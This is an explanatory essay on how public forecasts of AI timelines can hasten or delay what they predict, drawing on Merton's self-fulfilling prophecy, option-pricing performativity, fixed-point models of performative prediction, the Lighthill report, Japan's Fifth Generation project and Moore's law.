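# How public AI timeline forecasts become self-fulfilling or self-defeating

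## How a forecast can change what it predicts

An AI timeline forecast is a public statement of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or of how likely it is to do so by a given date. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date means little without its definition. Researchers, company heads, investors and government advisers make such forecasts, and other people act on them. For example, an investor may buy shares in a chip maker, a student may change field, a ministry may set up a research programme, or a rival laboratory may speed up. These actions can shift the date that was forecast, because the arrival of advanced AI depends partly on how much money, talent and computing power go into it, and on what governments allow.

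A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely or brings it about sooner, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely or delays it. Both ideas are much older than the debate about AI.

### The run on the bank

The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton imagined a run on the Last National Bank in 1932. The bank is sound, and much of its money is in forms it can quickly turn into cash. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. The bank soon fails, which makes the initially false rumour true.

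Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", which then makes the false belief come true. One of his examples was war: two nations convinced that they will fight build up arms against each other until they do. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. Merton also noticed that self-fulfilling prophecies produce misleading evidence. When a rumour ruins a bank that would otherwise have lasted for years, the prophet cites the ruin as proof of having been right from the start. Merton called this a "reign of error". A forecaster's record of success therefore does not establish whether the forecaster foresaw the outcome or helped to cause it.

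Merton mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote in 1948, where he called them "suicidal prophecy". He had already discussed them in a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of social action. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would gather in ever fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly in response, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described.

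Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that starts out false. That definition is too narrow for technology, because a forecaster can be right about when AGI would have come anyway and still hasten it by publishing. It is more useful to ask only whether publishing the forecast hastens or delays AGI. A forecast that hastens AGI can then count as self-fulfilling even if its date turns out wrong. For example, if AGI would have arrived in 2040, but a forecast of 2035 attracts money that brings it about in 2032, the forecast is self-fulfilling despite missing by three years.

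### Option prices and the kinds of performativity

The idea has had several names since Merton, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity" among them. Performativity is the power of a statement, model or forecast to change the thing it describes. The word goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, Austin told BBC listeners in 1956 that some sentences do something instead of reporting something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed it in detail by studying a single formula.

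The formula prices options. A call option gives its holder the right, but no duty, to buy an asset at a set price on or before a set date; a put option gives the right to sell. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published the theory in 1973, and MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, notes that the first modern options market, the Chicago Board Options Exchange, opened in the same year. For a call that the holder can use only on the final day, the price is

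C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂), where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K the set price, T the time left, r the interest rate on safe loans, σ the volatility of the share (how much its price swings) and N the cumulative normal distribution. A trader can reproduce the option's payoff exactly by holding the right quantity of the share, partly on borrowed money, and continually adjusting that quantity. The option must therefore cost the same as this portfolio, or somebody could buy the cheaper one and sell the other for a sure profit. Black, Scholes and Merton derived this by assuming that trading is free and continuous and that prices never jump.

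MacKenzie distinguishes four ways such a formula can bear on a market. Performativity is generic when people in the market use the formula at all. It is effective when, as a column in New England Diary puts it, using the tool makes something happen. It is Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when using the formula brings the market closer to what the formula describes. In counterperformativity, using the formula drives the market away from what it describes. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that generic performativity is not very interesting because it is true of every social practice. People make markets by acting, so the ideas they act on are bound to play a part. Barnesian performativity is a strong claim and needs evidence.

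Options trading offers some evidence that a pricing formula can change the prices it predicts. According to Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, early tests in 1972 found call options priced perhaps 30 to 40% above the formula's values, but by 1986 the typical gap for index options in Chicago was under 1%. *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) gives two reasons for the improvement. Traders used the formula for arbitrage, buying options it showed to be underpriced and selling those it showed to be overpriced, which moved prices towards it. The market also changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more realistic, for instance as trading became cheaper and quicker. But trading would have become somewhat cheaper even without the formula, because computers were improving anyway. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fit the formula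 itself caused, even in what is probably the best-documented example in the literature.

By October 1987, many large funds had adopted portfolio insurance, a technique drawn from option theory in which the manager sells stock-index futures as prices fall, in steps that imitate the payoff of a put option. One fund can do this without much effect on the market, but when many do it at once, their sales push prices lower and oblige them to sell again. On October 19, the Dow Jones average fell 22.6%, S&P 500 futures fell 29%, and the S&P 500 itself fell about 20%. The insurers' selling is a plausible case of counterperformativity, though how much of the crash it explains is disputed. Since then, puts that pay out only in a steep fall have cost more than the formula predicts. Brisset goes further, concluding from the crash that the formula was never self-fulfilling and that the market never fitted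 the theory.

MacKenzie compares that night to Merton's bank run because fears of bankruptcy threatened to cause bankruptcies across the financial system. The panic stopped short of that partly because a few people chose not to act on those fears, so the outcome of a prophecy can depend on a handful of people who control large sums. On Tuesday morning, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was still $400 million short until the chairman of its bank agreed to cover the gap, three minutes before trading began.

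Whether a forecast fulfills itself also depends on the facts. Healy reports that MacKenzie rejects the "crude claim" that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. Traders who relied on a bad enough formula would have lost money and dropped it. Similarly, belief in an AI timeline can attract funding for computers and researchers, but it cannot make a research method work.

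### Promises that become requirements

Option traders act on a formula within minutes, but a new technology takes years to develop and needs funding long before there is anything to sell. The sociology of expectations studies what happens in that interval. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that much of the momentum in science and technology comes from promises, especially where investors must keep paying before anyone has shown that the product is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as present images of what a technology will later be able to do. These expectations attract money and let people who have never met work towards the same goal.

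Harro van Lente, one of the founders of the field, described how a promise about a technology turns into a requirement. An engineer or a firm promises that the technology will do a certain thing. Once funders and colleagues accept the promise, put it on their agendas and commit money and staff, the engineer or firm owes them a result. The promise also puts pressure on people who never made it. A rival laboratory that ignores the target risks looking backward, and a supplier has to have the matching part ready in time. Their efforts make the promise more believable, which brings in more money. The usual example is Moore's law, the chip industry's expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double at regular intervals.

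The German sociologist Jens Beckert argues that hard-headed people accept promises of this sort because nobody can calculate the odds of something that has never happened. Investors and managers instead rely on what he calls fictional expectations, which are imagined accounts of the future that they treat as true when making a decision. An investor goes along with a business plan much as a reader goes along with a novel, knowing that none of it has happened, though the plan may still come true. An account has an advantage over competing accounts when other people find it convincing, and a dated forecast from a respected name presumably convinces more people than a vague hope.

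Informal forecasts can also change what they predict. Van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* compares official foresight exercises with the far more informal expectations that circulate in science and technology. AI timelines come from surveys and statistical models, but also from company heads' offhand remarks in interviews, which may well reach more investors.

### Forecasts that survive their own publication

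The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public forecast cannot be right if people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning that publishing an authoritative forecast of the economy causes economic activity, which changes the outcome.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. If p is the published probability of an event, the response function R(p) gives the event's real probability once people have reacted to p. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after everyone has responded to it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani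 and Simon proved that at least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the real probability.

For a single probability, the proof uses g(p) = R(p) − p. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If R is continuous, g must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square: a line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. Lifting the pencil corresponds to a jump in the response, and jumps are common because people often act only when a number passes some threshold.

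An invented example shows how much the theorem leaves open. Let the event be that AGI exists by a certain year. If the published probability is below 40%, investors stay out, research stays small, and the true chance is 20%. At 40% or above they come in, and the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who publishes 20% is correct. So is one who publishes 70%. The two could hold the same evidence and be equally honest, and afterwards each could show that the world had behaved as announced. Accuracy cannot choose between them. (The response jumps at 40%, and yet there are two fixed points: continuity guarantees one but is not always needed.)

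A forecast can also defeat itself by alarming governments. Suppose that governments restrict AI only if the published forecast is 40% or higher, and that the true chance is 70% without restrictions and 20% with them. Any forecast below 40% leaves the chance at 70%, and any forecast of 40% or higher lowers it to 20%, so no published number can be right, as Morgenstern feared.

| Published forecast | True chance if a high forecast attracts investors | True chance if a high forecast brings restrictions |
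|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% (forecast correct) | 70% |
| 30% | 20% | 70% |
| 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 70% | 70% (forecast correct) | 20% |

Gradual reactions change which forecasts remain correct once published. If governments tighten the rules little by little as the forecast rises from 35% to 45%, so that the true chance falls in a straight line from 70% to 20%, exactly one forecast remains correct, at about 41%. If investors instead come in gradually over the same range, a third self-consistent forecast appears at 38.75%, between the existing ones at 20% and 70%. This third forecast is unstable. A forecaster who publishes 39% finds that the true chance is 40%, revises to 40% and finds 45%, then revises to 45% and finds 70%, where the revisions stop. A forecaster who starts at 38% finds 35%, then 20%, and stops there. A difference of one percentage point in the first forecast therefore determines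 whether a large AI industry develops. This can happen only when the reaction is strong. If a one-point change in the forecast always changes the true chance by at most some fixed fraction of a point, repeated revision leads to the same answer from any starting forecast.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses two smooth response functions that are closer to everyday cases. In the first, the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast: R(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where p is the forecast, q is the chance without its influence, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of that influence. If q is 30% and α is one half, a forecast of 60% raises the true chance to 45%. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling but still 15 points too high. In the second, confident forecasts are self-defeating, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.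 Under Chan's formula, if a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, a public forecast of 90% lowers it to about 64%.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it, and forecasters seldom know how people will respond to a forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gave a method for finding forecasts that are correct in the sense of being calibrated. For example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently without knowing how people will respond, even if a small change in the forecast can sharply change their response. The proof requires that the outcome stay within fixed bounds and that the forecaster be allowed to choose partly at random. The forecaster repeatedly publishes a forecast, observes the outcome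 and adjusts, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

A forecaster can partly get around the problem of governments that become alarmed at 40% by randomizing the forecast, publishing 39.99% four times in ten and 40% the other six. The event then happens 70% of the time after the lower forecast and 20% of the time after the higher one, which averages out at 40%, as forecast. But this passes only those tests that treat 39.99% and 40% as practically the same number. When the two forecasts are checked separately, 39.99% is far too low and 40% is far too high.

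Perdomo's own example also shows that forecasters can improve their scores by influencing the event. In it, the event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but tells the public no more than a coin flip would and has an average squared error of 0.25. Publishing 0% would make the true chance 1%, and publishing 100% would make it 99%. Either would reduce the error to 0.01. A forecaster can get a good score by finding out how the world is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing it into a state that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

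The literature calls these two goals stability and optimality. In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a prediction rule is stable if no other rule does better in the world it has produced. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each rule is judged in the world that rule would produce. In general, neither property implies the other. Low error also doesn't make an outcome good. In the investor example, the expected squared error is 0.16 for the correct forecast of 20% and 0.21 for the correct forecast of 70%, because a 20% event is easier to predict. That is no reason to prefer a lower or higher chance of AGI, but scoring rules of this type can reward a forecaster for bringing about the world that is easier to predict.

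Perdomo's method also requires repeated predictions. A traffic service can publish thousands of them and measure how many drivers take the road it recommended. AGI will arrive at most once, so anyone who forecasts its date has no second round in which to measure how the public responded to the first. In the meantime, forecasters can only watch share prices, budgets and laws.

### What would have happened anyway

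A forecast changed an outcome if the outcome would have been different had nobody published the forecast. Track records are a poor guide to whether this happened. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the other, a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, the hospital arranges extra care, and the patient stays well. A track record would count the first prediction as correct and the second as wrong, whether or not the predictions changed the outcomes.

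In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study what would happen to a person with given characteristics if someone set their prediction by hand. More data of the ordinary kind may not reveal this, because people normally receive their predictions on account of their characteristics. For example, a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest cannot easily tell whether the risk or the interest made them default. The paper shows that when the prediction is a fixed function of the characteristics, the data cannot in general separate the two influences. Separation becomes possible under special conditions, such as when the predictions contain some randomness, or when they come in coarse steps that give nearly identical people different predictions.

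It is unusually hard to tell whether public AI forecasts affect what they predict, because forecasters and investors read the same evidence, such as new models, test scores and falling costs. When both groups become more optimistic at the same time, the forecasts may have influenced investment, or the evidence may have influenced both groups. AI timelines aren't randomly assigned, and there is only one world to observe, so researchers have to rely on historical work, which comes down to four questions.

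1. What exactly did the forecaster predict, and by when?
2. Who acted on the forecast?
3. What would those people have done without it?
4. Did the outcome move, and in which direction?

Dated documents are usually enough to answer the first two questions. An investor's letter that cites a forecast is better evidence than a share price that rose in the same week, and a letter from the time is better than a memoir, because people like to remember being persuaded by whatever turned out to be right. For the third question, it helps to know what the actors had already committed to before publication and what comparable people who ignored the forecast did. For example, if a firm had signed a contract for its computers six months before publication, the forecast did not cause the purchase.

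Enthusiasts and critics of forecasting most often skip the question of whether a forecast changes the outcome. A forecast can shift money from one company to another without increasing the total, or increase the total without bringing AGI nearer, if the money goes to the wrong method. Its effects can also cancel out, because a forecast that attracts investors may also prompt regulation. The final outcome for AGI is still unknown, so for now the evidence covers spending, hiring and policy, and any change in the date has to be inferred from these.

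### Plans, advertisements and demonstrations

People also credit forecasts with effects that have other causes. When the head of an AI company says the company will have AGI by 2030, the statement may be a forecast, a plan and an advertisement at once. If the company then hires engineers and builds data centres, it is carrying out the plan. It would have done the same if its head had kept the date private, so this work is not evidence that the forecast had an effect. Outsiders' responses to the date would be evidence, for example if a competitor brought its own programme forward or a minister contacted the company after hearing it.

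It is hard to tell a forecast from an advertisement, because both work by changing what people believe and speakers rarely reveal their motives. A practical test is whether the statement could turn out to be wrong. "AI will soon change everything" is too vague to fail this way, but a prediction that AI will have a specific ability by a specific date can, even if the speaker also hopes it will help sell shares. Scenarios, which are detailed stories of one possible future, may or may not be forecasts. Some authors present their story as likely and others expressly do not, but readers may take either kind for a forecast.

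A demonstration shows what a system can already do. Anyone who has watched a program write working software has a reason to invest that doesn't depend on a forecast. Companies often release a new system and predict its successor on the same day. In those cases, the demonstration is more likely than the forecast to have caused what people do next, unless they cited the predicted date or did something that only a predicted date would justify, such as ordering a power station that will not open for six years.

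## Government funding after the Lighthill report and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Two episodes from before 1990 make good test cases because their outcomes are known. In 1972, the British mathematician James Lighthill predicted that general AI research would keep disappointing people, and the field in Britain was then short of funding for a decade. In 1981, Japan announced a project to build intelligent computers within about ten years, and the United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own.

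### Lighthill's forecast

The founders of AI had set ambitious dates. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965, Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation.

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh were also pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman asked Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids. The Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy noted in a review of the report that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill spent two months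 on his survey, which the council published with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into three parts: advanced automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. The bridge included most work on general problem-solving, even when it involved no physical robot. He found respectable though modest progress in automation and brain models, but very little in the bridge. Chess programs, for example, still played at the level of English county club players four years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

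He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows enormously as its problem gets larger. A game with 30 moves available at each turn has 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and 729 million of six, so a much faster computer can look only slightly further ahead. Programs did well only when people had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, such as how to infer a molecule's structure from laboratory readings. Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table, had revived some researchers' hopes. Lighthill admired it, but pointed out that it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation about such a small world.

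Lighthill reported a general view among people who had studied this work that broad, self-improving systems were unrealistic before 2000. Some respected scientists disagreed, and had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill replied that anyone who heard such predictions in 1972 would be wise to check how earlier ones had turned out. He did not name Simon or Minsky, but their forecasts are the best-known examples of the optimism he had in mind. Optimists had helped the field win attention, but their failed predictions now counted against it.

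Lighthill also expected that bridge research would lose its prestige, and eventually its funding, if it kept failing. He knew his position was unusual for a forecaster, because he was writing for a body whose decisions could have "a very substantial influence" on the future of British AI. In Merton's example of a bank run, this would be like telling the largest depositor that confidence in the bank would soon fall.

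### Whether the pessimism fulfilled itself

An introduction to the report's online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council, lasting almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another major British programme until 1982. Williams (2024), in a history of AI at Edinburgh, calls these years a lean time and reports that by 1979 the university's AI department had only four academic staff. Disagreement among the department's leading figures over the report also contributed to its troubles. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, defended its work and asked for more money for computers, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided firmly with Lighthill, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). In 1974, Longuet-Higgins resigned and the university gave Michie a separate research unit.

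The forecast could plausibly have caused the failure it predicted. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie explained that American laboratories were accumulating AI programs that ran on the DEC-10. A British group without that machine had to write its own versions or do without. If the council refused to buy computers because British AI looked weak, British AI would fall further behind, which would then seem to justify the refusal.

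The rival explanation, that the methods of the time had stalled, has more evidence behind it. Much of the disappointment came before the report. The US National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1966 that machine translation had produced very little for its cost, and by 1972 robotics researchers in several countries were disenchanted. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued against Lighthill and wanted basic AI research to continue, but he judged much British work to be about seven years behind that of the main American laboratories. He thought Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of a sum like £1 million immediately.

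The American record offers a better test. By Michie's estimate, the United States was spending at least twenty times as much effort on AI as Britain, and the British council had no say over American research. If Lighthill's pessimism had been the main obstacle, American laboratories should have pulled ahead to general AI, but they did not. American funding also shrank in the mid- to late 1970s, as Roland and Philip Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded AI generously for about ten years until a new director demanded military uses and measurable milestones. The Lighthill report may have encouraged the cuts, but DARPA had its own reasons for them.

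Even in Britain, the report may have partly reflected doubts the council already had. The historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* shows that the council gave the supposedly independent inquiry a preliminary steer. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. A council that was already sceptical might well have refused Edinburgh's requests without Lighthill's report, although a famous mathematician's verdict made refusing easier.

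Lighthill's forecast about funding therefore probably helped to fulfil itself, in one country and for about ten years. His forecast about the technology came true for reasons that had little to do with its publication. His 25-year forecast period ended in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used very fast search and a great deal of chess knowledge supplied by people, much as Lighthill would have expected, and it could only play chess.

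### The Fifth Generation and the alarm abroad

The organisers of Japan's Fifth Generation project presented their plan to foreign guests at a Tokyo conference in autumn 1981, and the project began in 1982. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted computers that could reason with stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. Robert Cooper, then DARPA's director, thought the main motive was machine translation, which would free Japan from its language barrier. The unsigned web article *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West* puts the budget at over ¥57 billion.

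Because the project was a plan, the evidence of its effect as a forecast comes from the reaction abroad. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalled that government delegations left the conference believing that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make the country the world leader in computers. Treleaven wrote this for the project's own final evaluation, where there was reason to emphasise its influence, but British ministers gave a similar account at the time.

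In the United States, the best-known alarm came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* used the Japanese plan to forecast that the United States would soon lose another of its own inventions to Japan. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, presented the argument by comparing existing AI to an early hand-cranked car, and the Japanese, who were going to mass-produce AI, to Ransom Olds and Henry Ford.

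According to Roland, many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the bodies to meet the challenge. In April 1983, a senior congressional aide complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and advised him to spend much more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year of a new AI programme.

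Japanese firms had already taken much of the market for cars and memory chips, and this record made a forecast about AI believable to legislators, much as China's record in manufacturing does now. It also makes it harder to tell how much the forecast itself affected spending. The Pentagon had started a programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before the Tokyo conference, and expected to spend $320.5 million on it over six years. The loss of the chip market would probably have led to some of the later spending even if Japan had never mentioned AI.

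### Strategic Computing

The largest response was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1,000,417,775.68, on top of what the agency already spent on computer research.

Its history shows how a forecast can attract money even when the people using it don't believe it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that earlier budget cuts had left good researchers idle. He suggested a large new effort to Cooper in the autumn of 1981. Japan was unveiling its project at the same time, which Roland treats as a coincidence. In September 1982, Kahn proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He justified the amount by citing competition with Japan, which he believed planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology.

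Cooper and Kahn both visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and taking the wrong technical path. They still cited Japanese competition when arguing for the programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the programme into law in December 1983.

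Roland names four causes of the programme: Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese project, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. He calls it futile to guess what would have happened if one of them had been missing, but the documents allow a partial answer. Kahn had reasons for his request that did not depend on Japan, and his May 1983 draft replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main outside rival. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with problems in defence and recent advances in computing. DARPA would therefore probably have asked for some kind of programme even without the Fifth Generation. The Japanese threat mattered more in Congress, where Roland judges that it did more than any other argument to sell the programme. It probably made the programme larger and its approval quicker.

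Cooper also thought that Congress would not pay for research without dates. Kahn objected that nobody could schedule a breakthrough, and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. Cooper won, and DARPA asked experts to predict what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough funding. It arranged the answers on timelines that ran to 1993. One goal was a driverless reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners estimated that its software would need to apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. DARPA gathered these forecasts to obtain the money they depended on, and once Congress had paid, they became commitments in the way van Lente described.

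### MCC and Alvey

American companies also reacted to the Japanese plan. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, had been writing to the heads of computer companies about it. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data Corporation called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. Roland reports that members paid $150,000 to join, later $1 million, and put about $300 million into MCC over eight years. In 1984, Congress helped such consortia by reducing the damages they could face under competition law. Because MCC's members paid for the research themselves, it is better evidence of sincere alarm than speeches in Congress are, though some of its work, such as chip packaging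 and computer-aided design, was less closely related to AI.

The British government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom in 1982, at the computer industry's request. The government announced the Alvey programme on April 28, 1983. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the plan was to spend £350 million over five years, £50 million on universities and £300 million on industrial research. Companies would pay for half of the industrial research, leaving the government to pay about £200 million. Lord Trefgarne, who presented the plan to the House of Lords, said that Japan was "making a major national initiative" that individual companies could not be expected to match. When a member asked how much Japan was now spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report.

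The decision was out of character for Margaret Thatcher's government. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, set out to explain why ministers who preached leaving markets alone were funding one of the country's fastest-growing industries. Fear of Japan is part of the explanation, but it cost the Treasury less than the full £200 million because, according to Hansard, the money would "not add to existing allocations". Departments had to find it from their current budgets. The programme therefore moved government money towards computing, whereas Strategic Computing added to the total. By July 1985, the government had allocated £133 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

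Alvey covered software engineering, chips and user interface design as well as "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name for much of what people had previously called AI. It ended the lean years at Edinburgh, where, as Williams notes, the AI department expanded rapidly. The department was growing ten years after Lighthill because of a forecast about Japan, although nobody had solved the combinatorial explosion.

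### Money without the machines

The Fifth Generation project had not achieved its goals by 1992. Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence either. Roland reports that its speech and language research met or exceeded the targets set in 1983, and that a program for planning military transport proved valuable in the 1991 Gulf War. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and computer vision had seemed the most promising areas but did worst. DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. The programme helped to show that computers with very many processors working in parallel were practical, but they were hard to program, and most AI software of the time could not use them. In the early 1990s, DARPA turned from machine intelligence to fast computing for its own sake.

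The forecast of a Japanese lead in AI would very probably have been wrong even if nobody had responded to it. Cooper and Kahn had found Japan far behind before the United States spent any money in response to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning, and the Japanese project failed to meet its own technical goals. The US lead over Japan in AI and software engineering did grow during the following decade, but this is weak evidence that the warning defeated itself.

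Treleaven thought the project's main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research. Before 1981, European companies and universities had little contact, even within one country. Afterwards, joint research programmes became the normal way for governments to fund the field in Britain and in the European Community, which set up one called ESPRIT.

A forecast can change budgets and rivalries more directly than it can change technology. A government that believes a rival is ahead can vote to double its spending, and its rivals can then cite that vote as a reason to spend more themselves. But more spending could not make expert systems cope with situations their designers had not foreseen. The race that the 1980s forecasts predicted therefore took place, but it did not produce the predicted machines. Similarly, cutting Britain's small budget after the Lighthill report could do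 little to delay technology that much larger American budgets could not produce. In neither case did researchers have a method that kept improving with more money and computing power. If they had, an alarm like the one over Japan could have brought the predicted machines closer, even if the alarm was mistaken.

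## Moore's law and spending on AI computing

From the 1960s, chip makers had a method that kept improving with more investment. They also had a public forecast of how fast it would improve. Moore's law predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double regularly. AI companies now spend very large sums because of a similar expectation about computing power.

### Five points on a graph

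In 1965, Gordon Moore, who directed research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components to put on a chip to minimize the cost of each component. Processing a slice of silicon costs about the same however many components it carries, so adding more lowers the cost of each. But more complex chips are also more likely to have a flaw and be wasted, so beyond some point adding components raises the cost of each. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* reports that Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore drew a line through five data points, found that this number had doubled every year since 1959, and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975.

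In 1975, Moore, by then at Intel, lowered his predicted rate of growth. He calculated that since 1959 larger chips had multiplied the number of components by 20 and finer lines by 32, a combined factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design. He expected the gains from design to run out, and forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by 1980. According to Mollick (2006), Moore was relying on inside knowledge of a new type of memory chip that left designers little space to save. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost immediately.

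Until then, the forecast had probably not influenced anyone much. "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it," Moore told Mollick about the 1975 version. Its reputation grew after 1977, when Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted Moore's graph in two widely read magazine articles. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible, and had none for 1965 to 1968. Noyce didn't mention this, so readers saw almost twenty years of steady growth.

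The doubling time also kept changing. The popular figure of eighteen months probably comes from memory chips. Flamm (2017) notes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that their capacity was quadrupling every three years. Mollick measured transistors per square millimetre instead and found a doubling every 26 months.

### How the forecast became a schedule

A computer maker has to start designing a product before the chips for it exist. Meanwhile, the chip maker must prepare a factory, which needs new machines for printing patterns on silicon, and those machines need new materials. Each supplier has to start years ahead, and if one is late, the others have spent their money too early. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that Moore's law gave these firms a common target, so each could prepare its part without seeing all of the others' plans.

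Disco and van der Meulen (2009) report that laboratories planned their research to reach the values Moore's law predicted, and worked harder when a chip seemed likely to miss its date. They also describe firms using the predicted capacity to decide whether to develop products such as calculators and compact disc players, and governments subsidising companies at risk of falling behind. The promised doubling had become a requirement. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises can become requirements at several connected levels, which here were the laboratory, the company and the state. He and Arie Rip described expectations as future structures that people fill in by acting.

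According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore used his law to sell chips and outcompete other firms, but Intel could only keep up with it if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped to set up the official roadmaps. Intel used the law partly as a plan and partly as advertising. The suppliers' investments are better evidence that it worked as a forecast, because Intel could not order them to invest.

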